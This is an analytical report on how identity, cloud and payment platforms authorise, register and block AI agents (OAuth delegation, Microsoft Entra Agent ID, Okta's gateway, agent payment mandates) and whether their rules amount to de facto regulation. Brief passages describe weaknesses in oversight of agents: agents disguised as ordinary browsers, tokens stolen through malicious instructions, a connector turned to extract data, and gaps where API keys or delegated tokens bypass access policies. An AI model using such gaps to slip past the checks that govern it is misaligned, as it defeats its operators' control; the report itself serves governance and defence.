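# Identity and cloud platforms as de facto regulators of AI agent behaviour

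## How an AI agent gets permission to act

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions in other systems on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal. Agents answer customers, change code, book travel and buy things. They do almost all of this in systems that someone else runs, such as a mailbox, a database or a shop. They reach those systems through accounts, digital credentials, software catalogues and network services, many of which belong to a small number of companies. Those companies decide which agents to recognise, what the agents can access and when to cut them off. If an agent's owner has no easy way around such a decision, it can work as a rule of conduct even though no legislature made it.

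Identity and cloud platforms control what AI agents can do through systems that engineers originally designed to let people log in to websites and to let one program use another on a person's behalf.

### Who is asking, and what may they do

A chatbot that only writes text needs no permission. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a whitepaper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards organisation, distinguishes agents from such chatbots because agents act on outside services. An agent's model decides what to do while it is running, whereas older software follows instructions that a programmer fixed beforehand.

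Before acting on a request, the operator of an outside service must establish who is asking (authentication) and decide what that party may do (authorisation). A bank clerk's login proves the clerk's identity but does not entitle the clerk to approve a mortgage. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, separates the two because they fail in different ways: an agent can hold a genuine credential and still lack authority for its request. The review also treats a model's choice to use a tool as a proposal that another component must check, not as authorisation. Whoever runs that component can therefore block the action.

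### Lending access without lending a password

Before about 2010, a person who wanted one online service to fetch something from another often had to give the first service their password for the second. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), the standard that most of the web now uses instead, lists the problems with this. The outside program had to store the password, and it had full access to the account with no time limit. The user could block one program only by changing the password, which blocked all the others too. A break-in at any one program exposed everything the password protected.

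OAuth replaces the password with a separate pass. Hardt's example is a woman who wants a printing service to print photos that she keeps on a photo-sharing site:

1. The printing service sends her to an authorisation server, a login service that the photo site trusts.
2. She logs in there and approves the request. The printing service never sees her password.
3. The authorisation server gives the printing service an access token, a string of characters that stands for a particular scope (these photos, read only) and a particular lifetime.
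4. The printing service presents the token to the photo site, which checks it and hands over the photos.

This is delegation in its simplest form. The user grants limited authority, others can check the limits, and the user can withdraw the grant. Inside companies, the authorisation server usually belongs to an identity provider, a service that establishes who a user or program is and confirms that identity to other services. The standard lets one authorisation server issue tokens for many services. Staff can therefore log in once and reach everything, but one provider's refusal can also block access to many services at once.

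AI agents mostly use authorisation protocols that engineers first made for web applications and people, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a shared format from the AI company Anthropic for connecting models to tools and data. It relies on OAuth for permission, as *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* explains in a concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) from the US standards agency NIST. Of the 30 deployed agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), 20 support MCP.

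### Why agents strain the system

The printing service does one thing, which its programmers knew in advance, whereas an agent gets a goal and works out the steps as it goes. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes an assistant that has to write a report from approved records. It can process the records locally or send them to an outside analysis service. Both routes produce the report, but the second discloses the records to another company, and the user may never have thought about the choice.

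OAuth's scopes are too coarse to hold an agent to the specific task a user approved. In one of Zhou and Zhang's cases, a user allows an agent to send one summary to one person, Alice, but the system turns that into a general permission to send mail. The mail service correctly accepts the token as valid, and would also deliver the summary to Bob. Newer extensions let a token carry finer detail, but Surapani and colleagues regard the harder part, tying a task in plain language to an enforceable permission, as unsolved. Asking the user to approve every step doesn't solve this either. NIST warns in *Back to the Future*, a post on agent identity, that people who face a stream of prompts learn to click "allow" without reading.

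Agents also hand work to other agents. The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026) describes a request that passes from a person to a personal agent, then to a specialist agent, then to an outside company's agent. The service that receives the request may see only the last agent, not the person who started it. Limits on what an agent may do can also fail when it delegates work. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, an agent with permission to buy one item passes the job to two purchasing agents, each with permission to buy one item, and the user ends up with two. Checking each purchasing agent separately would not have caught the mistake, because neither exceeded its own limit.

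People commonly give agents their own passwords, session cookies and keys, so logs record the agent's actions as the person's. Members of the OpenID Foundation's group reported private equity firms whose assistants read deal documents under partners' logins, and insurers whose agents decided claims while logged in as human adjusters. These members' accounts name no firms, so they show that the practice exists but give little indication of how common it is. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reports that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as identities in their own right, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, which are fixed secrets that work for any program holding them.

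*The 2025 AI Agent Index* covered 30 agents and found no documentation that 21 of them disclose by default that they are AI. It also found that six agents identified themselves to websites with text resembling that of an ordinary Chrome browser.

### Separate credentials for the user, the agent and the grant

An influential proposal for fixing this came from South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*. They wanted any outside service to be able to verify that it was dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acted for a particular person, and that the person had granted the permission in question. Their design extends OAuth and its login companion, OpenID Connect, with three credentials:

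- A user ID token, which is the ordinary proof of login that websites already use.
- An agent-ID token, which identifies the agent and can describe its capabilities and limitations.
- A delegation token, which the user signs. It refers to both of the others, and it sets out what the agent may do, when the grant expires and where a service can check whether the user has cancelled it.

The user logs in to an identity provider, registers the agent there and issues the delegation token. A service that trusts the provider can then check all three. South and colleagues compare two ways of letting an agent buy a flight. The user can paste a credit card number into the prompt and tell the agent to stick to a budget, but that budget then holds only if the model is reliable and resists being tricked. Or the user can authorise the agent at a booking service that already stores the card and enforces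 a spending limit itself.

South and colleagues did not think plain-language instructions could enforce limits on an agent, because terms like "sensitive data" are too vague. They proposed that a model translate the user's instruction into strict rules about which files, accounts and sites the agent may use, and that the user approve the translation. A more important drawback for this report is that the design relies on a central identity provider that has to know the agent and that every service has to trust. They recognised this and discussed portable signed credentials that depend less on one provider, but judged that these would need considerable work to match the existing system at scale.

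Some of the proposal has since become practice. Otsuka and colleagues describe "on-behalf-of" tokens, which name the user and the agent in separate fields so that a service can record both. They rate the technology for identifying a running program as ready for production. They rate OAuth as only partly adequate because it handles a single hand-over of permission well but a chain of them badly. They found no production-ready standard that lets every service along a chain trace a request back to the person who began it. The most comprehensive draft then before the internet's main standards body had the placeholder "TODO Security" in place of a security analysis.

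By November 2026, Zhou and Zhang could cite a good number of research designs for the missing parts. Some issue tokens that can only lose permissions as agents pass them on. Others keep the real credentials with an intermediary, so they can't be stolen from the agent. Official guidance has moved more slowly. NCCoE, the NIST centre behind the concept paper, was still soliciting comments, according to its *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. Meanwhile, many vendors are building their own agent registries, credentials and policy tools, though South had warned in 2025 that these products worked poorly with one another.

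### Reordering printer supplies

Suppose an office manager tells the company's agent to reorder printer toner from the usual online shop and spend no more than $150. Some company can stop even this routine errand at any of five points.

An agent needs an access token before it can do anything, and the employer's identity provider issues it. Microsoft (with Entra) and Okta are familiar providers in offices, while Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Google provide identities for agents on their own clouds. The provider's system looks up the agent's record and refuses a token if there is no record or an administrator has suspended it. If the agent uses a manager's login instead, it passes the check, and the provider does not know that an agent was involved.

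**The access policy.** When the agent uses its token to try to place an order, software checks the request against a rule about which identities may reach which resources under which conditions. In the usual layout, as South describes it, one component intercepts the request, and another compares it with the rules and returns "permit" or "deny". The interceptor may be an agent gateway, a checkpoint that all the agent's tool calls pass through. The employer might allow orders of office supplies from approved shops up to $200 and send anything else to a human. Microsoft, Okta, AWS and Google all sell tools for this. The employer writes the rule, but only in terms that the product supports. For example, the employer can't limit the agent to buying toner if the product can only restrict which shops it uses.

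**The catalogue.** To communicate with the shop, the agent uses a connector, a small program that turns its request into the form the shop's ordering system expects. The connector came from a catalogue. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft run such catalogues, and there is also an open registry for MCP connectors. A catalogue's owner can reject the shop's connector or remove it later. Owners have reason to be selective. The OpenID Foundation describes a demonstration in which a connector offering a "random fact of the day" was harmless at first but later changed to extract private data. Without a connector, the agent may still be able to open the shop's website in a browser and click through it as a person would. This avoids both the catalogue and most of the controls the shop built for programs.

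The shop can still refuse an agent that the manager has permitted. A large retailer such as Amazon can block agents itself, while a smaller one may rely on a company like Cloudflare, whose network inspects traffic before it reaches the site. Either has to identify what is sending each request. Web Bot Auth, a protocol that lets automated clients sign their web requests, would help, but of the 30 agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests, and only seven published stable identifying details and network addresses. The shop may well block an honest agent that it can't verify, because the agent looks a lot like a scraper.

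**The payment network.** Visa and Mastercard can decline an agent's purchase, as they can a human's, and payment companies are now writing schemes specifically for agents. *Provable Authority* (2026) lists Google's Agent Payments Protocol, the Agentic Commerce Protocol from OpenAI and the payments company Stripe, and Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol. In Google's scheme, a manager signs a mandate with the instruction, such as toner for under $150, and then signs a second one to approve the particular basket. If the manager has authorised the purchase in advance, the agent can produce the second mandate itself, but only for a basket that meets the stated conditions exactly, which rules out one costing $160. *Law at the Speed of AI* calls this scheme the exception among current approaches because it takes steps towards a chain of authority that someone can trace back to a human.

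A late refusal can leave it unclear whether the agent's action went through. If the connection drops just after the agent submits the order, the toner may or may not be on its way. As Zhou and Zhang point out, cancelling the agent's permission at that stage blocks a second attempt but doesn't recall the first, so someone has to ask the shop whether it received the order.

The employer has much more control over some of these refusals than others. It configures its own identity provider and access policy, so a refusal there is often its own decision, within the limits of the product. It cannot make a catalogue list a connector or make a shop admit an agent, though it can buy its toner elsewhere. A card network's refusal is harder to avoid, because it also applies at every other shop where the agent would have paid with the same card.

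## When a company's rule amounts to regulation

An employer's access policy and a card network's rules for purchases by agents can both stop an order for toner. Only the card network's rules resemble regulation, because the employer can't change them, while it can rewrite its own policy whenever it likes.

A company engages in de facto regulation when it has no legal authority to regulate but makes and enforces a general rule of conduct that others cannot cheaply avoid. Four conditions have to hold:

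1. There is a general rule of conduct. It covers a class of agents or actions, as in "no agent may pay without a human's approval", rather than one agent on one occasion.
2. The rule's author is someone other than the people it binds.
3. The author enforces the rule. With agents this usually means refusing access, for instance by withholding a token or dropping a connector from a catalogue.
4. Avoiding the rule costs a lot. People may have to change vendors, do the work by hand, give it up, or risk losing an account they need.

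How fully a rule meets the fourth condition depends on who is trying to avoid it. An office that dislikes one online marketplace's ban on agents can buy its toner elsewhere. A merchant that makes most of its sales on that marketplace, and wants an agent to manage its listings, can't leave so easily. The ban may therefore amount to regulation for the merchant, even if it is only an inconvenience for the office. Anyone claiming that a company regulates agents has to specify which rule they mean and whom it binds.

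### Rules that fall short

A contract term that two companies negotiate, such as a delivery date, binds only those companies. But a vendor writes its standard terms once for all customers, who can only accept them or leave. Those terms can amount to regulation if leaving is expensive.

A product limitation constrains people even though no one has made a rule about their conduct. A vendor that never built a control to limit the office's agent to buying toner has taken no position on what agents should buy.

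Industry self-regulation doesn't meet the second condition, since the same companies write and follow the code of practice. But it can still become regulation for outsiders. Suppose the main agent developers agreed to label their agents as AI, and the owner of a large catalogue then turned away every developer that hadn't joined the agreement. Those developers would face a rule they had no part in writing.

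A technical standard describes how systems can work together, but following it is voluntary until someone who controls access requires it. If a website refuses every agent that doesn't sign its requests with Web Bot Auth, that requirement is the website's rule, regardless of who wrote the protocol.

Enforcement that a state has delegated to a company is harder to tell apart from enforcement of the company's own rules, because the refusal looks the same from outside. A bank enforces the state's rule when it turns away a customer because sanctions law requires it, but enforces its own when it turns away a legal business because it has decided not to serve that trade.

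### Where the idea comes from

In the 1990s, lawyers began to describe private design choices as a source of rules. Reidenberg (1997) argued in *Lex Informatica* that in networks "technological capabilities and system design choices impose rules on participants", alongside those that come from law. Network standards and system configurations determine who can get what information, and even a user's own preferences create local defaults. Reidenberg thought policymakers should recognise and encourage this second body of rules.

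The better-known version came from Lessig, another law professor, and Grimmelmann (2005) identifies Reidenberg as his main forerunner. *The Laws of Cyberspace* (Lessig, 1998) lists four things that constrain behaviour: law, social norms, prices and architecture. Architecture means the built world, such as a wall that blocks the view or a library entrance without a ramp. Its online counterpart is code, the software and hardware that determine whether someone needs a password or leaves a trace.

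Lessig compared the networks at the University of Chicago and Harvard. At Chicago, anyone could plug a computer into a wall socket and use the internet anonymously, because the provost wanted the university's rules to protect speech as much as the First Amendment does. Harvard admitted only machines registered by members of the university, so it could monitor what each machine did. Both networks ran on the same basic internet protocols, but Harvard had added a layer of control on top, much as companies now add agent registries on top of ordinary logins.

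In a later essay, *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace*, Lessig observed that companies were building systems to identify people online without any government telling them to. The design of these systems mattered because it would determine how much people revealed about themselves. One kind of digital certificate could prove only that its holder was an adult, while another would also disclose the holder's name, address and citizenship. Lessig warned that if governments stayed out, private interests would make these design choices.

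Cohen (2023) calls Lessig's scheme a "simple, flat taxonomy" of forces that are supposedly different in kind. But on Harvard's network, an administrator made a rule and technicians implemented it in software, so it is hard to separate the rule from the architecture.

Black (2002) argued in *Critical Reflections on Regulation* that if anything that constrains behaviour counts as regulation, the word covers most of social science. She agreed that regulation need not come from the state, but kept intention in her definition. For her, regulation is a "sustained and focused attempt to alter the behaviour of others", guided by set standards or aims and intended to produce a result the regulator has at least roughly identified. It may involve setting standards, gathering information and modifying behaviour. An identity platform can set standards through its access policies, gather information through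 its logs and modify behaviour by refusing requests.

On this view, markets, norms and technologies don't regulate by themselves, but a regulator may use them. A library without a ramp regulates people only if someone left the ramp out to keep them away. Lessig is closer to this view than the slogan "code is law" suggests, since he stresses in the later essay that people write the code and choose what it does.

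The four conditions follow Black on intention and on separating regulation from the state, but they are stricter because they also require that the rule be hard to avoid. Black counts a rule that changes no one's behaviour as regulation, though ineffective. The extra requirement is needed because a platform that people can easily bypass has much weaker means of enforcement than a legislature, which can send the police when people ignore its law.

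*The New Gatekeepers* (Van Loo, 2020) gives the clearest account of delegated enforcement, in which US agencies require large companies to police smaller ones. Facebook has to monitor app developers' privacy safeguards, American Express has to monitor its debt collectors and call centres, and BP has to monitor the operators of offshore oil platforms. The companies write inspection rights into their contracts and must pressure or punish any violators they find.

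Van Loo explains why this can work better than hiring an auditor. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, first ordered Facebook to have an outside auditor certify its privacy practices. The auditor's main sanction was refusing to sign, and Facebook could then hire another. Facebook can sanction an app developer by ending business with it, which may ruin the developer. An identity or cloud platform can do similar harm by cutting off a company whose agents depend on it.

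A state's rule can be hard to tell apart from a company's own rule when the state's order is vague. One order required Google to bind its service providers by contract to maintain "appropriate" privacy protections. Google then had to decide what was appropriate, and to that extent it was making rules as well as enforcing them. Van Loo worries that companies make such decisions without public consultation and that courts are unlikely to overturn them.

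### From cloud computing to agents

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) applies this line of thought to AI. It focuses on the most advanced models, which need data centres with tens of thousands of specialised chips. Most developers rent that computing power or get it from a close partner. The companies that supply it could therefore act as intermediaries between governments and AI developers, as airlines do when they check passengers' identities and deny boarding under aviation rules.

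Heim and colleagues proposed that these suppliers protect models from theft, record how much computing power each customer uses, verify customers' identities and activities, and restrict access for those who break the rules. The rules could come from a government or from the supplier itself. If a supplier refused a developer that lacked a government licence, that would be delegated enforcement. A supplier could also write its own safety conditions into its terms of service, which would be de facto regulation if developers could not get computing power elsewhere.

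In 2024, suppliers of raw computing power could already cut off a customer's account, and often did. According to Heim and colleagues, they couldn't cut off a particular model for its behaviour without looking at the customer's code or data. Identity providers and agent gateways can see more of what agents do because they handle individual requests. A gateway can block a single email and let the agent carry on with everything else, so its operator can enforce much more detailed rules of conduct than a supplier of computing power can.

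Governments have taken up parts of the proposal, mostly to control exports. In January 2024 the U.S. Department of Commerce (2024) proposed a rule that would have American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers. President Trump later revoked one of the two executive orders behind the rule, and AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists the rule as not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. A bill from June 2026 would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

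In November 2026 the US went further, issuing an interim final rule to stop companies from remotely renting chips that export controls forbid them to buy (Haslam, 2026, *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*). A cloud company that turns away a Chinese customer under this rule is applying the government's standard. The rule concerns who may use the chips and has little bearing on how an agent behaves.

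Researchers have extended the argument beyond model training. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that the same cloud companies also serve inference, the running of finished models, and could in principle apply the same customer checks there. *Using the NANDA Index Architecture in Practice* (2025), which deals with agents directly, proposes that computing and security companies enforce many of the legal and business restrictions on agents' transactions so that agent providers don't have to.

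*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) notes that critics consider customer checks by cloud companies incompatible with privacy rules, and questions whether monitoring on the necessary scale would be legal or commercially viable. This is less of a problem for identity platforms, because their customers choose to buy the monitoring. *AGL-1* (2026), a survey and proposal on AI governance in companies, describes Google's registry, gateway and identity service for agents, and Microsoft's Agent 365, which Microsoft calls a control plane for agents. Amazon and IBM also sell governance tools.

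### The argument and how it could fail

The case for calling these companies regulators has four premises and a conclusion:

1. AI agents need access to systems that other people run in order to act.
2. That access passes through a few firms.
3. Those firms set general, enforced conditions on how agents behave.
4. The people affected cannot practicably go round them.
5. So those firms regulate AI agents.

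The first premise would be false of any work an agent can do entirely on its owner's machine, such as sorting photographs or editing a local file. If most valuable work moved onto owners' machines, the argument would matter much less, but for now most of that work takes place in other people's systems.

Refuting the second premise would require showing that organisations commonly run their own identity systems or spread their agents across many independent vendors. The products in *AGL-1* show that the largest cloud companies sell these checkpoints, but not how much of the market each company holds, which is a question about lock-in.

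Open models are a partial answer to the second premise. *Beyond Training* cites an argument that highly capable open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, make control through the cloud partly obsolete, because people no longer need a handful of cloud companies to run them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) puts such models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. But a model running at home still needs access to its user's mailbox, so open weights remove the dependence on the cloud company but not on the mail service.

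The number of firms also matters less than whether their rules differ. If fifty vendors all ban the same thing, a customer has no more choice than with one vendor, but two vendors with different rules may provide enough choice.

The third premise fails if the firms require only payment and correctly formatted requests, or if their customers write all the rules that govern conduct. Customers do write many of these rules. Website owners, though, set rules for other people's behaviour. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) quotes standard clauses such as "no bots" and "no credential sharing", and describes terms of service as private regulation. According to the paper, existing law and practice give platforms and cloud security companies almost unlimited discretion to block agents.

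The fourth premise is the weakest. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that if one cloud company refuses a customer, the customer can split its work among several others or move it to another country. Pattison and colleagues describe an arms race in which people soon find a way past each new defence against agents. They call the present arrangement an unstable de facto settlement, whereas "regulation" usually implies something more stable.

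In 1998 Lessig could set this problem aside because most people had to live with the code as they found it. He wrote that "hackers might choose", but hackers were an exception. They are less of an exception now, as Pattison and colleagues report that coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex have made it easier for ordinary users to send agents into parts of the web that are meant to exclude them.

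Even so, evasion is easier for some than for others. A hobbyist can try to disguise an agent as a person. A hospital or an insurer would find it hard to run its business on disguised agents, because it has to satisfy auditors, honour contracts and protect its reputation. The fourth premise is therefore more plausible for large organisations than for individuals, at least where the organisation can't easily change vendors. The premises support the conclusion that platforms regulate agents for particular rules and groups of people, but not in general.

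Which companies act as regulators may also change. *Superplatforms are Strategically Compelled to Counteract AI Agents* (2025) argues that agents could shift gatekeeping power from today's platforms to the companies that provide the agents. Those companies would then decide what to rank first and where to send each request, so users wouldn't necessarily be better off.

### The objection from property and contract

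Someone could accept all four premises and still deny that the companies' rules are regulation. On this view, a company that sets rules for its own servers, which customers sign contracts to use, is no more a regulator than a shopkeeper who turns away dogs. Lessig likewise conceded that Harvard, as a private institution, was free to allocate its resources as it wished.

The objection is right about the legal basis of the company's power. A company may usually refuse an agent because it owns the system or the contract allows it. *Superplatforms* adds that a user's authorisation does not give the agent an unrestricted right to enter. But the legal basis of a rule doesn't determine how much it constrains people. In a town where one company owns all the houses and offers all the jobs, residents live under the company's rules even though its power rests entirely on property and contract.

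A company's rule can be both a contract term and a form of regulation. The companies in Van Loo's cases use contracts to police others on the government's behalf. Rules also affect some people who have no contract with the company imposing them, as may happen when a security company's network blocks someone's agent from a website.

*Delegation Rights* (2026) points out that an agent working inside a customer's account isn't necessarily an outsider in the way an app developer or merchant is. Economists who study platforms usually ask whether a platform should open itself to such outsiders. But the customer already has the right to use the account, and the dispute is about whether she may choose how she uses it. A complete ban on agents may protect the platform from a new intermediary between itself and its customers.

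The objection succeeds when people have a good alternative. If a customer can get the same service from another vendor on terms she prefers, the rule is an ordinary part of a bargain.

A company's power to regulate is not necessarily bad. A rule that agents may not use stolen passwords could meet all four conditions, and few people would want it removed. Those who developed the idea disagree about its value. Reidenberg wanted policymakers to encourage rule-making through technology, Lessig saw a threat to liberty, and Van Loo thought company enforcers were too new and too little studied to endorse. Whether a particular rule is justified also depends on other factors, such as who can challenge it.

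### Three invented cases

A company forbids all agents to read its payroll files. An administrator enters the rule in the identity provider's software, which then refuses a token to any agent that requests access to them. The rule is general and the software enforces it, but the identity provider isn't regulating anyone. The agents work for the employer, so the employer has restricted itself and can repeal the rule at any time. A payroll clerk who wants an agent's help may consider the rule regulation, since the clerk didn't write it and would have to change jobs to escape it. But an employer has legal authority to direct its staff's work, and using that authority is ordinarily called management rather than regulation.

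A year later the employer changes its mind and wants one agent to check payslips for errors. The administrator finds that the vendor has deleted the setting that would have allowed this, for every customer. If the vendor did so to save on maintenance because hardly anyone used the setting, the change is a product limitation. But if the vendor decided that no agent should handle pay data, it has made a general rule for other people, and that rule is de facto regulation if the employer can't move its logins elsewhere without great expense.

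The employer faces the same restriction in both cases. Reidenberg's account would cover both, because a design choice constrains people whatever the reason for it, but Black's definition depends on what the vendor was trying to do. A vendor's motives are hard to see from outside, though its behaviour gives some clues. A vendor with a policy against agents in payroll will probably try to block workarounds, and it may make exceptions for customers who can show that they are careful. One that only wanted to save on maintenance has little reason to object if customers find another way.

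In the third case, a woman runs an open-weight model on her own computer and lets it use her browser, which is already logged in to her bank, her email and several shops. The agent has no credential of its own, no catalogue lists it and no cloud company runs the model. Pattison and colleagues describe people using OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in much this way to reach pages behind logins and paywalls. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) recommends similar agents, which serve their users and get them past the barriers around closed platforms. If an identity provider announced that every agent must register, she could ignore it without consequence, so the provider would not be regulating her.

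The websites where she has accounts still have some power over her. Amazon, WhatsApp and others restrict automated access in their terms, and a site that detects her agent can close her account. The head of product at X has threatened to ban users who experiment with agents of this kind. She may not care about losing an account at a shop she uses twice a year, but she may well switch the agent off if she could lose the email address she uses to log in everywhere else.

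## Registration and access rules inside organisations

A hobbyist can ignore an identity provider's rules, but a company's agent usually needs the company's provider to give it access to the mail system, shared files and purchasing software. Someone first has to register the agent, so that the company knows it exists and who is responsible for it. An access policy then determines which systems the agent may use. Microsoft sells tools for both steps, and its documentation shows which decisions customers make and which Microsoft makes for them.

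### Registering an agent with Microsoft

Entra is Microsoft's identity provider, and Entra Agent ID is the part of it that deals with agents. Administrators see and manage those agents through a second product, Agent 365, which Microsoft launched in May 2026. An employer that wanted to register the toner agent would go through these steps:

1. Someone creates an agent identity blueprint, a template for agents of one kind. The blueprint holds the credentials that its agents rely on.
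2. That person names a sponsor, who is accountable for the agent. Microsoft requires a sponsor for every blueprint, whereas an owner, who looks after the technical side, is optional.
3. The blueprint creates an agent identity, which is the record for this particular agent. The agent identity has no credentials of its own, so the blueprint obtains access tokens for it, as Microsoft explains.
4. The agent goes into the Agent 365 registry, an inventory of all the company's agents. Microsoft's development kit does this automatically. A developer who creates the blueprint with their own code has to add the registry entry separately, and administrators won't see the agent there until that happens.
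5. When the company no longer needs the agent, it deletes the blueprint. This also deletes every agent identity and agent user account that came from it.

Registration lets a company find an agent, identify it in its logs and trace it to a responsible person. It does not test how the agent behaves, so a registered agent may still be badly designed.

The sponsor is the most unusual part of the scheme. Microsoft's *Add and manage owners and sponsors for agent identities and blueprints* describes owners as technical administrators and sponsors as the people accountable for an agent's purpose, lifecycle decisions and access reviews. For the toner agent, the owner might be someone in IT and the sponsor the office manager. A sponsor can disable an agent, but only an owner or administrator can switch it back on, according to *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a log of changes to Microsoft's documentation.

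A record can name a sponsor even when no one is paying attention. Microsoft lets a whole group act as sponsor, and each member may assume that another is keeping watch. When a sponsor changes roles or leaves the organisation, a workflow offered by Microsoft can transfer the sponsorship automatically. Rencore, which makes software for overseeing Microsoft systems, lets customers count how many of each blueprint's sponsors have disabled accounts.

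Companies may also forget to delete agents. *Microsoft Entra Agent ID* describes an inactivity policy that Microsoft is previewing for this problem. The policy notifies the owner after 60 days without activity, disables the agent after 90 and deletes it after 455. An administrator has to turn the policy on and can choose which agents it covers.

### How Okta, Amazon and Google differ

Okta doesn't run a large cloud or an office suite, so most of the agents it hopes to manage run on other companies' products. Its product Okta for AI Agents looks for agents a customer already has, including ones that staff set up without telling the IT department, and gives each an identity and a human owner. The customer can keep another identity provider for its staff, in which case Okta accepts that provider's confirmation that a person has logged in and adds its own controls over what that person's agent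 may do.

AWS introduced Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity in 2025. It gives an agent an identity as a running program and accepts logins from outside providers such as Okta and Entra. It also has a vault for the tokens and keys the agent needs for other services, so developers don't have to put them in the agent's code. Google Cloud ties an identity to each agent a customer deploys on Vertex AI, so administrators can name that agent in the same kind of access rule they use for staff and other programs.

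One agent can be subject to more than one of these schemes. A company may run an agent on Amazon's cloud and also want it in Microsoft's registry. Microsoft instructs customers to connect the two with an Amazon access key that has permission to list, run and delete their agents. In November 2026 Microsoft announced connections that need no stored key, and said that agents from connected platforms would automatically receive an Entra identity. The agent then has an identity with both Amazon and Microsoft, and each company can block the agent from the systems it protects.

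### How many organisations register their agents

Organisations had registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365 by November 2026, according to Microsoft (2026). That figure doesn't show what share of all agents they registered, or how many organisations deliberately chose to register them. Every new agent from Copilot Studio, Microsoft's agent-building tool, gets an Entra identity, and KBY Technologies' *Copilot Studio Entra Agent ID* reports that customers can't opt out. Microsoft began automatically moving older Copilot Studio agents to Entra identities in September 2026.

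*The Integrator Advantage* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) cites a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, in which 68% of organisations could not clearly distinguish human activity from that of AI agents. It gives no sample size, survey date or sponsor. The figure is consistent with Otsuka and colleagues' finding that few organisations give agents their own identities, though the two figures measure different things. Companies that sell identity products pay for many surveys on this subject and benefit from alarming results, so the figures are better evidence that the problem is common than of its exact size.

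Registration makes agents easier to tell from people. Microsoft lets administrators filter Entra's sign-in records by whether an agent was involved. But this works only if the agent signs in as itself rather than with an employee's password.

Some companies are putting off buying identity security tools for agents because they don't know what they need. The research firm Omdia asked people in charge of identity at large organisations what kept them from investing in identity security for agents, and their most common answer was uncertainty about the risks. *Oktane '26 brings clarity to AI agent identity security*, by the Omdia analyst Thiemann, reported this result in September 2026 but did not give the sample size.

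### How Entra decides a request

Conditional Access, the part of Entra that applies access policies, checks each request for an access token before Entra issues one. Each token is for one holder and one resource, so an agent that uses two tools typically needs two tokens, as Microsoft's *Conditional Access for agent identities* explains.

Entra identifies the holder and the resource, looks for policies that cover both, and checks whether those policies' conditions are met. An administrator can apply a policy to a single agent, to every agent from one blueprint, or to every agent with a given label. For example, a company could label each agent by the sensitivity of the data it handles and block those marked "Confidential" from a particular system. The policy would also cover any agents with that label that the company adds later.

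Microsoft's *Target agent identities in Conditional Access policies* lists only one condition for agents acting under their own identity, the agent's risk level, and only one action, blocking access. When a person's login looks suspicious, Entra can prompt for a second proof of identity, but an agent can't respond to such a prompt. An agent's access request succeeds if no policy blocks it and the agent has permission to use the resource. A company that wants to allow only approved agents therefore has to block all agents and list the approved ones as exceptions.

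The risk level is low, medium or high. It depends on six kinds of evidence, which Microsoft lists:

- The agent tries to reach resources that it doesn't usually use.
- It signs in much more often than usual.
- It tries and fails to reach something it isn't authorised to use.
- It signs in on behalf of a user whose own account looks compromised.
- An administrator confirms that someone has compromised the agent.
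- Its activity matches attack patterns that Microsoft knows about.

Microsoft classes all six detections as "offline", meaning that the system makes them after the activity rather than during the sign-in. An attacker who takes over an agent may therefore have some time to use it before its risk level rises. Conditional Access also checks an agent only when it requests a token, typically when the old one expires or after a critical event, so it doesn't check everything the agent does with the token.

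A more surprising limitation is that Conditional Access ignores policies that name only an agent when the agent acts for a logged-in user. Suppose the office manager asks an agent in a chat window to order toner. The agent exchanges the manager's token for one that works with the purchasing system, but the new token still belongs to the manager, so Conditional Access applies the policies for the manager. If the same agent orders toner overnight, on a schedule and under its own identity, the policies for the agent apply instead. An administrator who has restricted the agent may not realise that the restrictions don't apply when a person is using it.

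Some agents have their own user account, with a mailbox and calendar, so that they can work as members of a team. Policies for "all users" don't cover these accounts, so the administrator has to select them separately. If such an agent runs on a managed computer, a policy can also require the computer to meet the company's security standards.

Conditional Access has no effect when an agent uses an API key, because the service accepts the key without the request going through Entra. This is a large gap if shared keys are as common as Otsuka and colleagues report. Requests to the agent pose a similar problem. Microsoft warns that if an agent accepts instructions without requiring a login, an outsider who finds its address can use whatever access the agent already has. This could happen even if the agent is properly registered, with a sponsor and a strict policy.

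### What a gateway adds

An agent gateway checks an agent's individual actions. Okta gives the example of a developer who gives an agent access to the code-hosting site GitHub and the messaging service Slack by pasting a long-lived token for each into the agent's settings. The agent can then use both services at any time, and someone who tricks it with a malicious instruction may be able to steal the tokens, which are stored in an unprotected file.

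A developer using Okta's Agent Gateway connects the agent to the gateway rather than directly to each tool. Each time the agent tries to use a tool, the gateway identifies the agent and the person it is working for, and checks whether policy allows the agent to use that tool. The gateway then supplies the credential for the service, such as GitHub or Slack, without showing it to the agent, and records the call. An administrator can cut off the agent's access at the gateway without changing the keys for every service behind it.

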